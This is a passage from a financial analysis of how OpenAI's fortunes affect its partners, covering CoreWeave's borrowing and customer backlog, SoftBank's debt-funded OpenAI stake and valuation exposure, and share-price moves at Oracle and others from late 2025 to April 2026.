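The March loan was the first of its kind with an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave. Moody's rated it A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade. Lenders have almost no claim on CoreWeave itself if the subsidiary fails to pay, so CoreWeave's own credit can't explain such a high rating. The lenders must have been confident in the customer. For the OpenAI loan, lenders wanted both a higher interest rate and a guarantee from CoreWeave.

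Demand for CoreWeave's May loan, soon after the April report, was still strong enough for the company to cut the rate by half a point from its first offer, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. In August CoreWeave paid more to borrow. The likely reason, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), is that the August loan lasts about five years and the contracts behind it only about three. CoreWeave has to renew the contracts or find new customers for the chips before it has repaid the loan.

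### OpenAI's shrinking share of the backlog

CoreWeave responded to the April report by saying that OpenAI was not its only customer (Farhath, 2026, *CoreWeave Tries To Shrug Off Ripple Effect From OpenAI’s Warning*). That was true, and OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's backlog had been falling fast.

| End of | CoreWeave's backlog | OpenAI's contracts | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $25.9bn | $11.2bn | 43% |
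| September 2025 | $55.6bn | up to $22.4bn | 40% |
| March 2026 | $99.4bn | up to $22.4bn | 23% |
| June 2026 | $104bn | up to $22.4bn | 22% |
| September 2026 | $132.5bn | up to $22.4bn | 17% |

The figures for March 2025 are from TechIntelPro (2025), and the later backlog totals are from CoreWeave (2025), Zacks (2026), Fortune (2026) and CoreWeave (2026). OpenAI's percentages of the backlog from September 2025 onward are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the contracts' original maximum value by the backlog at the time. The true percentages should be lower because the backlog no longer includes revenue CoreWeave has already earned from OpenAI. In November 2025, management said that no customer made up more than about 35% of the backlog, down from 85% at the start of the year, according to Alpha Spread (2025). OpenAI's part was therefore at most about $19.5 billion, rather than $22.4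 billion.

The September 2026 figure could also be too low, because CoreWeave listed OpenAI among the customers that expanded their business with it that quarter but didn't give an amount. About one sixth is a reasonable estimate unless the expansion was very large.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has now committed more money to CoreWeave than OpenAI has. It agreed to pay up to $14.2 billion in September 2025 and up to about $21 billion more in March 2026. The two deals total up to about $35 billion, more than a quarter of the September 2026 backlog before subtracting anything already earned. Relying more on Meta and less on OpenAI made CoreWeave safer, because Meta has a huge advertising business and doesn't need to raise money from investors to pay its bills.

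Microsoft is still a large customer, and CoreWeave added Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, in early 2026. Financial firms had committed nearly $10 billion by then, according to CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Most of that came from the trading firm Jane Street, which added $6 billion of capacity in one quarter, according to the Miami Herald's *CoreWeave CEO sends strong signal on 2027 revenue dominance*. Ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion.

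AI developers without an investment-grade rating, including OpenAI, made up less than 30% of CoreWeave's backlog at the end of March 2026, according to Zacks. OpenAI alone could account for up to 23% of the backlog, so it was probably most of that group and the main concern for investors who worried about whether CoreWeave's riskier customers could pay.

OpenAI may also matter more to CoreWeave's revenue over the next few years than to its backlog. Spread evenly over five years, OpenAI's $22.4 billion in contracts comes to about $4.5 billion a year, roughly a third of the $13 billion or so that CoreWeave expected to earn from all customers in 2026. OpenAI's payments hadn't reached that level by early 2026. Two customers that CoreWeave doesn't name provided 45% and 20% of first-quarter revenue, and the larger is probably Microsoft. If OpenAI was the smaller, it paid about $416 million that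 quarter, compared with the $1.1 billion that an even spread would imply. Most of OpenAI's money was therefore still to come when the April report appeared.

### Why the shares stayed sensitive

OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's backlog fell because CoreWeave signed other customers while its OpenAI contracts stayed the same size. CoreWeave borrowed heavily to serve the new customers. Its debt rose from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $46.9 billion by November 2026, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026).

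Debt makes shares more sensitive to bad news of any kind. At $109 a share, CoreWeave's stock was worth about $59 billion in April 2026, and its debt was about $30 billion. If bad news about OpenAI had cut the value of the whole business, debt and shares together, by 5%, or about $4.5 billion, CoreWeave would still have owed its lenders the full amount. Shareholders would have borne the entire loss, and their shares would have dropped about 7.5%.

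On 11 November, after the shares had jumped almost 20% in a day, the stock was worth only $31.6 billion. The same 5% cut would then have been $3.9 billion, more than 12% of the stock's value. By this rough measure, CoreWeave's shares had become about 60% more sensitive to a given change in the value of its business. That would more than offset a modest drop in OpenAI's importance. The calculation assumes that lenders lose nothing, so it slightly overstates the effect on shareholders.

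The debt figures don't include leases that haven't started. By the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had signed $40.7 billion of these leases, with terms of five to sixteen years, and had promised up to $19.6 billion more in rent for a single site. Like Oracle, it will owe rent on many buildings after its current customers' contracts end.

CoreWeave already pays more in interest than it earns from its operations. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating profit of $207 million, net interest costs of $846 million and a net loss of $709 million. Interest had been $311 million a year earlier, and CoreWeave expected it to reach $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

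The rise in interest is less alarming than it sounds because revenue grew just as fast, and interest took about 23% of revenue in the third quarter of both years. Companies like CoreWeave also pay for chips and buildings before these earn anything, so a fast-growing one will look worse than a mature one. But CoreWeave has to pay interest on time even if a customer pays late, and it has no profit to absorb a bad quarter.

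Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, argued in November that CoreWeave earns a pre-tax return of only 2% to 3% on the money invested in it. He has an interest in saying so, but the accounts roughly support him. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out costs such as pay in shares, was $379 million in the third quarter. At that rate, CoreWeave would earn about $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of its debt alone, while interest on the debt is about 7%. The return should rise once the equipment still under construction starts earning, but CoreWeave doesn't expect an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028.

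Until then, CoreWeave needs to keep raising money. In the first quarter of 2026 its operations generated $3 billion of cash and it spent $7.7 billion on equipment and data centers, so its free cash flow was minus $4.7 billion. In April alone it raised $6.8 billion from bonds and $1 billion from new shares. It also had $6.1 billion of debt to repay by the end of the year and another $5.7 billion in 2027. It planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for all of 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue.

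News about OpenAI can therefore hurt CoreWeave even if OpenAI pays every bill. If lenders begin to doubt AI companies in general, CoreWeave will pay more to borrow or be able to borrow less, even when the loan funds work for customers unconnected to OpenAI. CoreWeave warns in its quarterly report that even "the perception of negative changes in demand from our top customers" would harm its business.

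CoreWeave's management plans to rely less on lenders. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, said in November 2026 that he expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of the company's spending in 2027. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. If the money arrives, CoreWeave would be much less vulnerable to nervous lenders. But customers need cash to pay in advance, and OpenAI would have to get much of its share from its own investors.

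## SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and how it was paid for

SoftBank paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI between September 2024 and October 2026, and it borrowed much of that money. OpenAI owes SoftBank no payments comparable to those it owes Oracle and CoreWeave.

### The purchases

| Date | SoftBank paid | Valuation of OpenAI behind the price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2bn | $157bn at the first purchase |
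| April 2025 | $7.5bn | $260bn |
| Other purchases, April 2025 to March 2026 | $2.4bn | probably $500bn for most of it |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5bn | $260bn |
| 1 April 2026 | $10bn | $730bn |
| 1 July 2026 | $10bn | $730bn |
| 1 October 2026 | $10bn | $730bn |

The yearly totals used to make the table come from SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2026), and the $157 billion comes from the Korean news outlet 머니투데이's *오픈AI 투자 대박…소프트뱅크, 연간 순이익 5조엔 '사상 최대'* (2026). The $2.4 billion is the rest of that year's spending after the two big payments. Most of it probably went to buying shares from OpenAI's employees. SoftBank was in a group of investors buying $6.6 billion of these shares in October 2025, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to CNA's *SoftBank profit more than doubles to $16.6 billion on OpenAI gains*.

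SoftBank became a large shareholder in OpenAI through a deal it signed in March 2025. It agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion and supplied $30 billion itself. The $260 billion in the table is OpenAI's "pre-money" valuation, its value before the new investment. Most of SoftBank's payment depended on OpenAI reorganizing its for-profit business, which it did that October. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion in December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

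The wait benefited SoftBank because by October other investors were investing in OpenAI at a $500 billion valuation, while SoftBank could still buy at the lower March price.

In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, again at a fixed price but a much higher one. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three equal payments, all at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. SoftBank had made only one of these payments when the April report came out. Unless the deal's closing conditions weren't met, it had to buy another $20 billion of shares at February's price, so it could lose money on shares it didn't yet own if their value fell.

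### Why reports gave both 11% and 13%

News reports in April 2026 put SoftBank's stake in OpenAI at either 11% or 13%. Both figures came from SoftBank, which owned about 11% after its December payment and expected to own about 13% once it had made all three payments in 2026.

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI on 28 April was probably a little under 11%. SoftBank valued its shares at $79.6 billion on 31 March, according to Quartz (2026). That was 10.9% of OpenAI's $730 billion valuation before the funding round, but 9.3% of the $852 billion valuation that included the $122 billion OpenAI was raising. Each $10 billion payment added about 1.2 percentage points, so SoftBank had an estimated 10.5% after the April payment, 11.7% after July's and 12.9% after October's.

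SoftBank therefore spent $30 billion to raise its stake by about two points. Much of the money only offset dilution from the new shares issued to other investors.

SoftBank calculated its 13% stake by counting all the shares OpenAI was due to issue in the round and shares promised to employees. It left out warrants (rights to buy new shares) held by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. If the foundation used them, SoftBank's percentage would shrink.

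### Raising the money

SoftBank usually pays for a big investment with a *bridge loan*, a short-term loan that covers the cost until the borrower arranges longer-term financing. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, explains in the company's *Fiscal 2025 in review* that the best time to sell a holding isn't necessarily when SoftBank needs cash for a new investment. In the year to March 2026, SoftBank invested $44 billion, almost three-quarters of it in OpenAI. It raised $49.6 billion by selling holdings and issuing bonds, and arranged another $15 billion of bridge loans, including $8.5 billion for OpenAI.

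In October 2025 SoftBank sold all 32.1 million of its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion, and it planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It also sold shares in the phone company T-Mobile US, and by the end of March 2026 it had only $2.1 billion of those left. By putting money from these sales into OpenAI, SoftBank exchanged shares it could sell on any trading day for shares that are not traded on any stock exchange.

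SoftBank was much less willing to sell Arm, the chip designer it owns about 90% of. Goto thinks selling a holding means giving up its future gains, so SoftBank prefers to borrow against its shares while conditions allow. In December 2025, the month it paid OpenAI $22.5 billion, SoftBank borrowed $11.5 billion against Arm shares, according to HK01's *願景基金利潤瀉99%！孫正義豪賭OpenAI 科技賽道正不斷蠶食利潤* (2026). By February it had also increased a similar loan secured on SoftBank Corp., its Japanese mobile business, to 1.2 trillion yen, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank returns to profit in Q3 as OpenAI bet drives valuation boost*.

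These are *margin loans*, in which the borrower pledges shares and must add collateral or repay early if the shares fall far enough. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion against shares worth $25 billion and agrees that the loan will never exceed half the value of the shares. If the shares fall to $16 billion, the loan can be at most $8 billion, so the company must repay $2 billion or pledge more collateral, probably while markets are falling.

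In January 2026 S&P warned that SoftBank's creditworthiness was under pressure from its faster investing and a sharp drop in Arm's shares, according to The Business Times' *SoftBank swings to profit on valuation boost from OpenAI bet*. Sharon Chen, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said SoftBank had more than $20 billion to refinance that year. She thought it could raise money by selling assets, but would then have fewer holdings that were easy to sell.

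On 27 March 2026, SoftBank arranged a far larger bridge loan of up to $40 billion from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The banks took no collateral, and SoftBank had to repay them by 25 March 2027. It drew $10 billion on 1 April and paid the same amount to OpenAI that day, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

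SoftBank had about $22 billion of cash and similar resources at the end of March, too little to repay a fully drawn bridge loan. It needed longer-term funding within the year, and in April it sought a $10 billion margin loan secured on its OpenAI shares.

Some lenders had doubts, and SoftBank scaled the plan back, 머니투데이 reported in mid-May. By then the target was $6 billion, according to a headline carried in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 每经网. The original $10 billion was only about a ninth of the $89.6 billion at which SoftBank valued its stake after the April payment. The lenders may have distrusted that valuation, but they may have worried more about how to sell the shares. A bank can sell seized Arm shares on the Nasdaq, but it would have to find a private buyer for seized OpenAI shares, probably just when OpenAI is in trouble.

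The April report came at an awkward time for SoftBank, which still owed OpenAI $20 billion, had less than a year to replace the bridge loan, and was asking banks to accept OpenAI shares as security. It repaid the bridge loan six months early, in September 2026, largely by borrowing elsewhere.

### Profits without cash

SoftBank carries its OpenAI shares at *fair value*, which is its estimate of what they would sell for. It updates the estimate every quarter and records any change as a profit or loss. Since the shares have no market price, the best evidence is what investors paid in the latest funding round. If a company owns 10% of a startup and new investors value the startup at $500 billion, up from $300 billion, the company records a profit of $20 billion without receiving any cash.

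By the end of March 2026 SoftBank had recorded $45 billion of gains on OpenAI, all but $1.1 billion of that in the previous twelve months. By the end of September 2025 its right to buy more shares at the old $260 billion valuation had added 1.18 trillion yen, about $8 billion, to its profits, although it didn't pay for those shares until December.

SoftBank's net profit for the year to March 2026 was 5 trillion yen ($31.7 billion), the highest ever for a Japanese company. Its pre-tax gains on OpenAI were 6.73 trillion yen, so without them SoftBank would probably have made a loss.

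The main weakness of the profit figure is that it relies on a valuation of $852 billion, which applies the price of the new shares to every existing share. New money amounted to about 14% of that total, and nobody knows what price the other 86% would fetch if its owners tried to sell. A less serious weakness is that SoftBank helped to set the price. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *SoftBank Vision Fund posts $46B gain from OpenAI investment* that SoftBank co-led the 2026 round. But it supplied only $30 billion of the $122 billion, and the other investors had good reason not to overpay.

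A lower round would reverse the profits just as a higher one created them. SoftBank's holding after the October payment was worth $109.6 billion at the 2026 price. If the next investors valued OpenAI at 20% less, SoftBank would have to record a loss of about $22 billion, more than two-thirds of its record annual profit. Again no cash would move. Because SoftBank bought many of its shares cheaply, OpenAI's valuation would have to drop by about 41%, to roughly $500 billion, before the whole stake was worth less than it cost. (This ignores any special rights attached to SoftBank's shares.)

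SoftBank also has some discretion over when to recognize a fall in OpenAI's value. It kept OpenAI at the March 2026 price through the end of September, according to *SoftBank-Aktie*, an analysis on the German site AktienCheck. There had been no new funding round to justify a change. But traders don't wait for one, so SoftBank's shares can fall long before its accounts show a loss.

### What a cut to OpenAI's value would do to SoftBank

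SoftBank asks investors to judge it by two other measures. *Net asset value*, or NAV, is the value of its investments minus its net debt. The *loan-to-value ratio*, or LTV, is net debt divided by the value of the investments. A company with $100 billion of investments and $20 billion of net debt has a NAV of $80 billion and an LTV of 20%. SoftBank's policy is to keep its LTV below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency. It also aims to hold enough cash to repay the bonds due over the next two years.

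At the end of September 2026 SoftBank had a net asset value of 59.8 trillion yen and net debt of 11.3 trillion, according to Trading Center's *SoftBank crolla del 14,48% a Tokyo* (2026). Its investments were therefore worth 71.1 trillion yen, and net debt was 15.9% of that, which matches the loan-to-value ratio SoftBank reported. Its stake in OpenAI accounted for $99.6 billion of the investments, or about 15.7 trillion yen.

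| Trillion yen, except LTV | Investments | NAV | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | 71.1 | 59.8 | 15.9% |
| OpenAI worth 10% less | 69.5 | 58.2 | 16.3% |
| OpenAI worth nothing | 55.4 | 44.1 | 20.4% |
| All investments worth 36% less | 45.2 | 33.9 | 25% |

A 10% cut to OpenAI's valuation would take about 1.6 trillion yen, or 2.6%, off SoftBank's NAV. Writing off OpenAI would remove about a quarter of NAV but leave LTV at about 20%, below SoftBank's normal limit of 25%. Its other investments would then have to fall by 18% before LTV reached that limit. If all its investments, including OpenAI, fell by the same percentage, the drop would have to be about 36%.

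The exchange rate hardly affects this estimate. The 15.7 trillion yen assumes about 158 yen to the dollar. SoftBank Group used a rate of 153.74 in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026), about a repayment that September, and 162.39 for the end of June. At those rates, a 10% cut to OpenAI's valuation would reduce NAV by 2.6% or 2.7%.

The September accounts leave out the last $10 billion payment, which SoftBank made the next day with money from bonds. If nothing else had changed, that payment would have left NAV the same but raised LTV to nearly 18%. A 10% fall in the value of its OpenAI stake would then have reduced NAV by 2.9%.

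A bigger reason to treat the 15.9% with care is that SoftBank leaves loans secured on particular assets out of its net debt and subtracts them from the value of its investments instead, according to a note in its annual report. This lowers the ratio. SoftBank's credit line secured on Arm shares had grown to $25 billion by September. If SoftBank had drawn all of it, adding the loan back to both net debt and the value of the investments would raise LTV from 15.9% to about 20%. The method is defensible because lenders on the Arm loan can claim only the pledged shares. But SoftBank would surely try hard to keep those shares, so in practice it would probably treat the loan like any other debt.

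SoftBank was more exposed to OpenAI in April than in September because the rest of its portfolio was worth less. Its net asset value (NAV) was 40.1 trillion yen on 31 March. A 10% fall in OpenAI's valuation would have cost SoftBank about $11 billion, or 4.4% of NAV, counting both the shares it owned and those it had promised to buy.

### Why the shares move more than this

SoftBank's shares fell more than 9% on 28 April. If the shares had moved exactly in line with SoftBank's net asset value, and only OpenAI's value had changed, investors would have had to cut their valuation of OpenAI by more than a fifth in one day. That seems far too much for a report about missed targets, so other factors must have added to the fall.

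SoftBank's net asset value (NAV) rose from 40.1 trillion yen in March 2026 to 72.3 trillion in June, then fell to 59.8 trillion in September, while OpenAI stayed at the same price in SoftBank's books. Arm probably accounts for most of those swings, since it and OpenAI make up most of NAV. Changes in Arm's share price don't appear in SoftBank's profits, because Arm is a subsidiary, so the profits alone make SoftBank look more dependent on OpenAI than it is.

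Arm doesn't protect SoftBank much against bad news about OpenAI, because the values of Arm and OpenAI both depend on continued heavy spending on AI. On the September figures, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value alone would reduce SoftBank's NAV by 2.6%. If the same news also made everything else SoftBank owned fall by 5%, NAV would fall by 7.3%.

SoftBank's shares also trade for much less than its NAV per share. Investors discount many holding companies this way, for reasons including tax, doubts about management and the difficulty of selling the assets. SoftBank's NAV is unaudited and mostly pre-tax. Management put the discount at 39.8% in August 2025. By 19 November 2026 SoftBank's market value was about 20 trillion yen, around a third of its September NAV. The comparison is rough because the value of its holdings had changed since September.

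A change in the discount can move the share price more than a change in the value of the assets. Suppose NAV is 100 yen a share and the discount is 40%, so the shares cost 60 yen. OpenAI then loses 10% of its value, which takes NAV to 97.4 yen. If investors also become a little more nervous and want a discount of 45%, the shares drop to 53.6 yen. Three-quarters of that fall of almost 11% comes from the wider discount.

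Some of the discount reflects disagreement about OpenAI. Nico Rosti, an independent researcher, argued in November that the market was pricing in the chance that SoftBank's next valuation, or the next headline about OpenAI's revenue, would change the stake's value, according to ETV Bharat's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026). But this can't explain the whole discount. SoftBank's market value in mid-November was about 39 trillion yen below its September NAV, and the entire OpenAI stake was worth only about 17 trillion yen. Even if investors had valued the stake at zero, that would account for less than half of the gap.

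Bad news about OpenAI also threatened hopes that it would soon list on a stock exchange. In the spring of 2026 it was aiming to list by the end of the year at a valuation of about $1 trillion, which would make SoftBank's full 13% worth some $19 billion more than at the price of the last round. It might matter even more that SoftBank would have shares it could sell on any trading day, and that banks would be much happier to lend against them. *米オープンAIへの投資利益でソフトバンクGが過去最高益* (2026), from the Japanese news site マイナビニュース, quotes an analyst who thought a listing could improve SoftBank's credit standing. If OpenAI missed its targets, the listing might come later or at a lower price, and SoftBank would have to go on paying interest in the meantime. Its interest bill was 266 billion yen ($1.7 billion) in the quarter to June 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier.

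SoftBank could face demands for cash long before its LTV reached 25%. Lenders on the Arm loan can ask for cash or early repayment if Arm's shares fall far enough, even if SoftBank's other investments hold their value. SoftBank had this loan in April, and in August it added a $10 billion loan with terms linked to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares. HK01 describes the new loan as secured on SoftBank's OpenAI shares, but Observer, in a later and more detailed account, reports that SoftBank didn't pledge them and instead provided cash collateral and a guarantee. A big fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares can still force SoftBank to add collateral or repay early.

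The risk for shareholders is that lenders on both loans demand cash at once. News that made investors lose faith in OpenAI would probably lower Arm's share price too, so SoftBank would have to raise money while its most valuable holdings were losing value. At the end of September it had about 5 trillion yen ($32 billion) to draw on, including cash, bonds and unused credit lines. If that ran short, SoftBank might have to sell Arm shares while their price was falling, which would push down the value of the shares it still had pledged.

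## September 2025 to April 2026: investors turn against OpenAI's partners

In early autumn 2025, a link to OpenAI could lift almost any company's shares. Oracle's 36% jump in September was the most dramatic case. Weeks later, Shopify and Etsy shares rose sharply after OpenAI added an instant buying option to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Fast Becoming a Whale in Stock Market It Has Shunned* (2025). Investors assumed that anything OpenAI needed was worth building and that everyone involved would eventually be paid. By February 2026 they were starting to doubt this, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*.

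Vlastelica (2025), in *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount*, traces the doubts to August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to mixed reactions. But Oracle's jump and the rallies that followed came after August, so the doubts can't have hurt share prices much until later in the autumn.

### A remark about government support

On 5 November 2025, at a Wall Street Journal conference in California, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could "backstop" the borrowing behind AI data centers, meaning it would promise to repay lenders if the borrowers couldn't. According to KTVZ, Friar said this could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let companies borrow more against the same amount of shareholders' money. In the same interview she complained that there wasn't enough "exuberance" about AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says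 Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025).

That evening Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the country had at least five major developers of advanced AI and that "if one fails, others will take its place", according to ITPro. This offered Oracle's shareholders little reassurance, since a rival that replaced OpenAI would have no duty to take over its contracts with Oracle.

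AI shares fell the next day, but the remark probably explains little of the drop. Oracle lost about 2%, almost the same as the Nasdaq composite's 1.9%, according to Baystreet's *AI Stocks in Reverse Again, Dow Skids 300+*. Traders were also reacting to figures showing the largest October job cuts in more than 20 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Rattled by Job Woes as AI Winners Sink* (2025).

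The remark did more damage to OpenAI's reputation as a borrower, because a company that can easily borrow on its own has little reason to mention government guarantees. Altman didn't help when a podcast host asked him how OpenAI could commit to spending so much more than it earned. He answered, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer."

On 24 November, Nicolas Cote-Colisson, an analyst at the bank HSBC, estimated that OpenAI's revenue would fall about $207 billion short of its spending plans through 2033. To close the gap, OpenAI would have to earn more, control its costs better, sell shares or borrow. The estimate looks reasonable in hindsight. A few months later, OpenAI itself forecast that it would burn $218 billion from 2026 to 2029, although the two figures cover different periods.

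### Gemini 3

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, an AI model that quickly topped the widely followed LMArena leaderboard. The investment firm D.A. Davidson called it the "current state of the art", and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said he was "not going back" to ChatGPT. A week later Alphabet's shares were up 11% over five days, while Oracle's were down more than 10%, according to *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google’s revenge* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

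Oracle's shares had fallen more than 30% over the month, so they had lost roughly 22% before those five days. Gemini 3 therefore sped up a decline that had already begun.

The fall in SoftBank's shares is better evidence that investors were worried about OpenAI in particular. The shares fell 10.9% on 21 November and 9.95% on 25 November, the next trading day in Tokyo. Japan's Nikkei 225 was flat on the 25th and several other Japanese AI shares rose, according to Invezz's *SoftBank shares plunge as Google’s Gemini sparks fears over OpenAI’s competitiveness* (2025). Kazuaki Shimada, chief strategist at IwaiCosmo Securities, said investors were worried about whether ChatGPT could compete with Gemini. SoftBank's shares fell 40% over the month, according to Sherwood News' *Alphabet vs. Altman* (2025).

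A better Google model mattered to OpenAI's suppliers because every user who switched to Gemini left OpenAI with less money for Oracle's computing power or AMD's chips. Alphabet also had plenty of cash to pay for its own AI, while OpenAI had to keep raising more. Many traders responded by buying shares in Google and its suppliers and betting against companies close to OpenAI. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT.

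### Oracle's December results

In September investors had bid up Oracle's shares after it reported a surprisingly large backlog. On 10 December it reported a backlog of $523 billion, again more than analysts expected ($519 billion), but its shares fell 11% the next day to $198.85, according to Ford and King (2025) in *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*. The fall cut the company's market value by about $69 billion.

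Investors were now looking at what it would cost Oracle to deliver the backlog. Capital expenditure for the quarter was about $12 billion, roughly 45% more than analysts had expected, and Oracle raised its forecast for the year to May 2026 by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. Free cash flow for the quarter was minus $10 billion. Cloud revenue grew 34% but was slightly below estimates. Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, wrote that investors kept expecting extra spending to produce revenue faster than it does.

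Lenders were nervous too. The price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years rose to about 141 basis points, the highest since April 2009. Roytburg (2025), in *Oracle’s collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard*, points out that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were also selling bonds to pay for data centers, but had higher credit ratings and strong free cash flow. Traders had come to use insurance on Oracle's debt as a general gauge of AI risk, so some buyers were probably hedging against a wider AI slump rather than an Oracle default.

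Kirk Materne, an analyst at Evercore ISI, had written before the results that part of the gloom around Oracle came from growing skepticism about OpenAI. He said investors wanted to know how Oracle could adjust its spending if OpenAI's demand changed. This was hard to answer because Oracle had already signed $248 billion of long leases.

### Trouble at the building sites

On 12 December, two days after the results, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labor and materials (*Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025)). Oracle's shares fell more than 4%. The company denied any delays at sites it needed to meet its contractual commitments, but did not rule out delays elsewhere. Shortages were plausible, as Jonathan Koomey, a data center researcher, told Fortune that large transformers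 can take four to five years to arrive.

A late site hurts Oracle because it pays interest on the money it has borrowed for longer before it can charge OpenAI.

On 17 December, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl Capital would not fund a $10 billion data center for OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan. Blue Owl had been the main backer of Oracle's largest American sites. Oracle's shares closed down 5.4%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Wall Street closes lower as AI funding jitters drag tech stocks* (2025), though the Nasdaq also fell to a three-week low that day.

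The two sides gave different explanations. Blue Owl thought the Michigan leases were less favorable than those in its earlier deals with Oracle, according to a Reuters source in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks from $10 billion* (2025). Oracle said its development partner had chosen a better investor and that talks were on schedule, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025). Either way, investors could see how much Oracle relied on outside funders to pay for its data centers. If those funders became more selective, Oracle would have to offer them better terms or raise the money itself.

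In late January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Microsoft's market value fell by $360 billion that week, although investors were also unhappy about how much it was spending on AI.

Oracle then made its own position worse by posting its "highly confident" statement about OpenAI on X on 2 February. Its shares had risen about 2% in early trading that day, thanks to its fundraising plan, but they began to fall within minutes of the post and closed lower, at $160.06. The venture capitalist Alex Kolicich called the post "bank-run language". But the price of insuring Oracle's debt fell 17% that day, which suggests that the fundraising plan also contributed to the fall in the shares, because it was better for lenders than for shareholders.

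On 6 March Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their first site, in Abilene, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs (*Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026)). OpenAI had turned the expansion down several weeks earlier, according to Gardizy's *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion*. The expansion would have added 600 megawatts, equal to about 13% of the 4.5 gigawatts in the July 2025 agreement. OpenAI said it would expand at other sites instead, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026).

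SoftBank's shares fell 9.8% on 9 March, the next trading day. ForkLog's *Investors Disillusioned with SoftBank’s Bold Bet on OpenAI* attributes the fall to the Abilene news, but it was only about 5 percentage points more than the fall in the Japanese market as a whole, and some of that difference may reflect how volatile SoftBank's shares are.

Other companies still wanted data centers in Texas. Meta considered leasing the Abilene expansion site, and by 27 March Microsoft was taking on a Texas project that OpenAI had not wanted (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). This partly supports Oracle's argument that it could replace OpenAI if it had to. But Meta was considering a lease from Crusoe, the developer, and a customer that deals directly with the developer may not need Oracle.

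### OpenAI's partners against Alphabet's

Bloomberg tracked the change in mood by comparing a basket of shares in companies connected to OpenAI with a basket tied to Alphabet. The table shows the figures Bloomberg published in December, February and April.

| Period | OpenAI-linked basket | Alphabet-linked basket |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to early December 2025 | +74% | +146% |
| Start of 2026 to mid-February 2026 | −13% | +22% |
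| End of 2024 to late April 2026 | about +75% | more than +300% |

The December figures are from Vlastelica, the February ones from Advisor Perspectives (2026), and the April ones from NDTV Profit. If the baskets stayed the same, $100 invested in OpenAI's partners had grown to $174 by early December but was still worth only about $175 in late April. The same investment in Alphabet's partners was worth $246 in December and more than $400 in April. OpenAI's partners were down 13% for the year in February, so they must have recovered somewhat by late April.

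Some professional investors had expected a recovery. In February Brian Barbetta of Wellington Management, an investment firm, said he had seen no evidence that rivals' success was meaningfully hurting OpenAI's growth or usage. D.A. Davidson, which had warmly praised Gemini 3 in November, upgraded Oracle's shares because it had become more positive about OpenAI.

Bloomberg's articles name the main companies on each side but don't list the baskets' holdings or weights. OpenAI's are Oracle, CoreWeave, AMD, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. Alphabet's include the chip designer Broadcom and three smaller hardware makers, Lumentum, Celestica and TTM Technologies.

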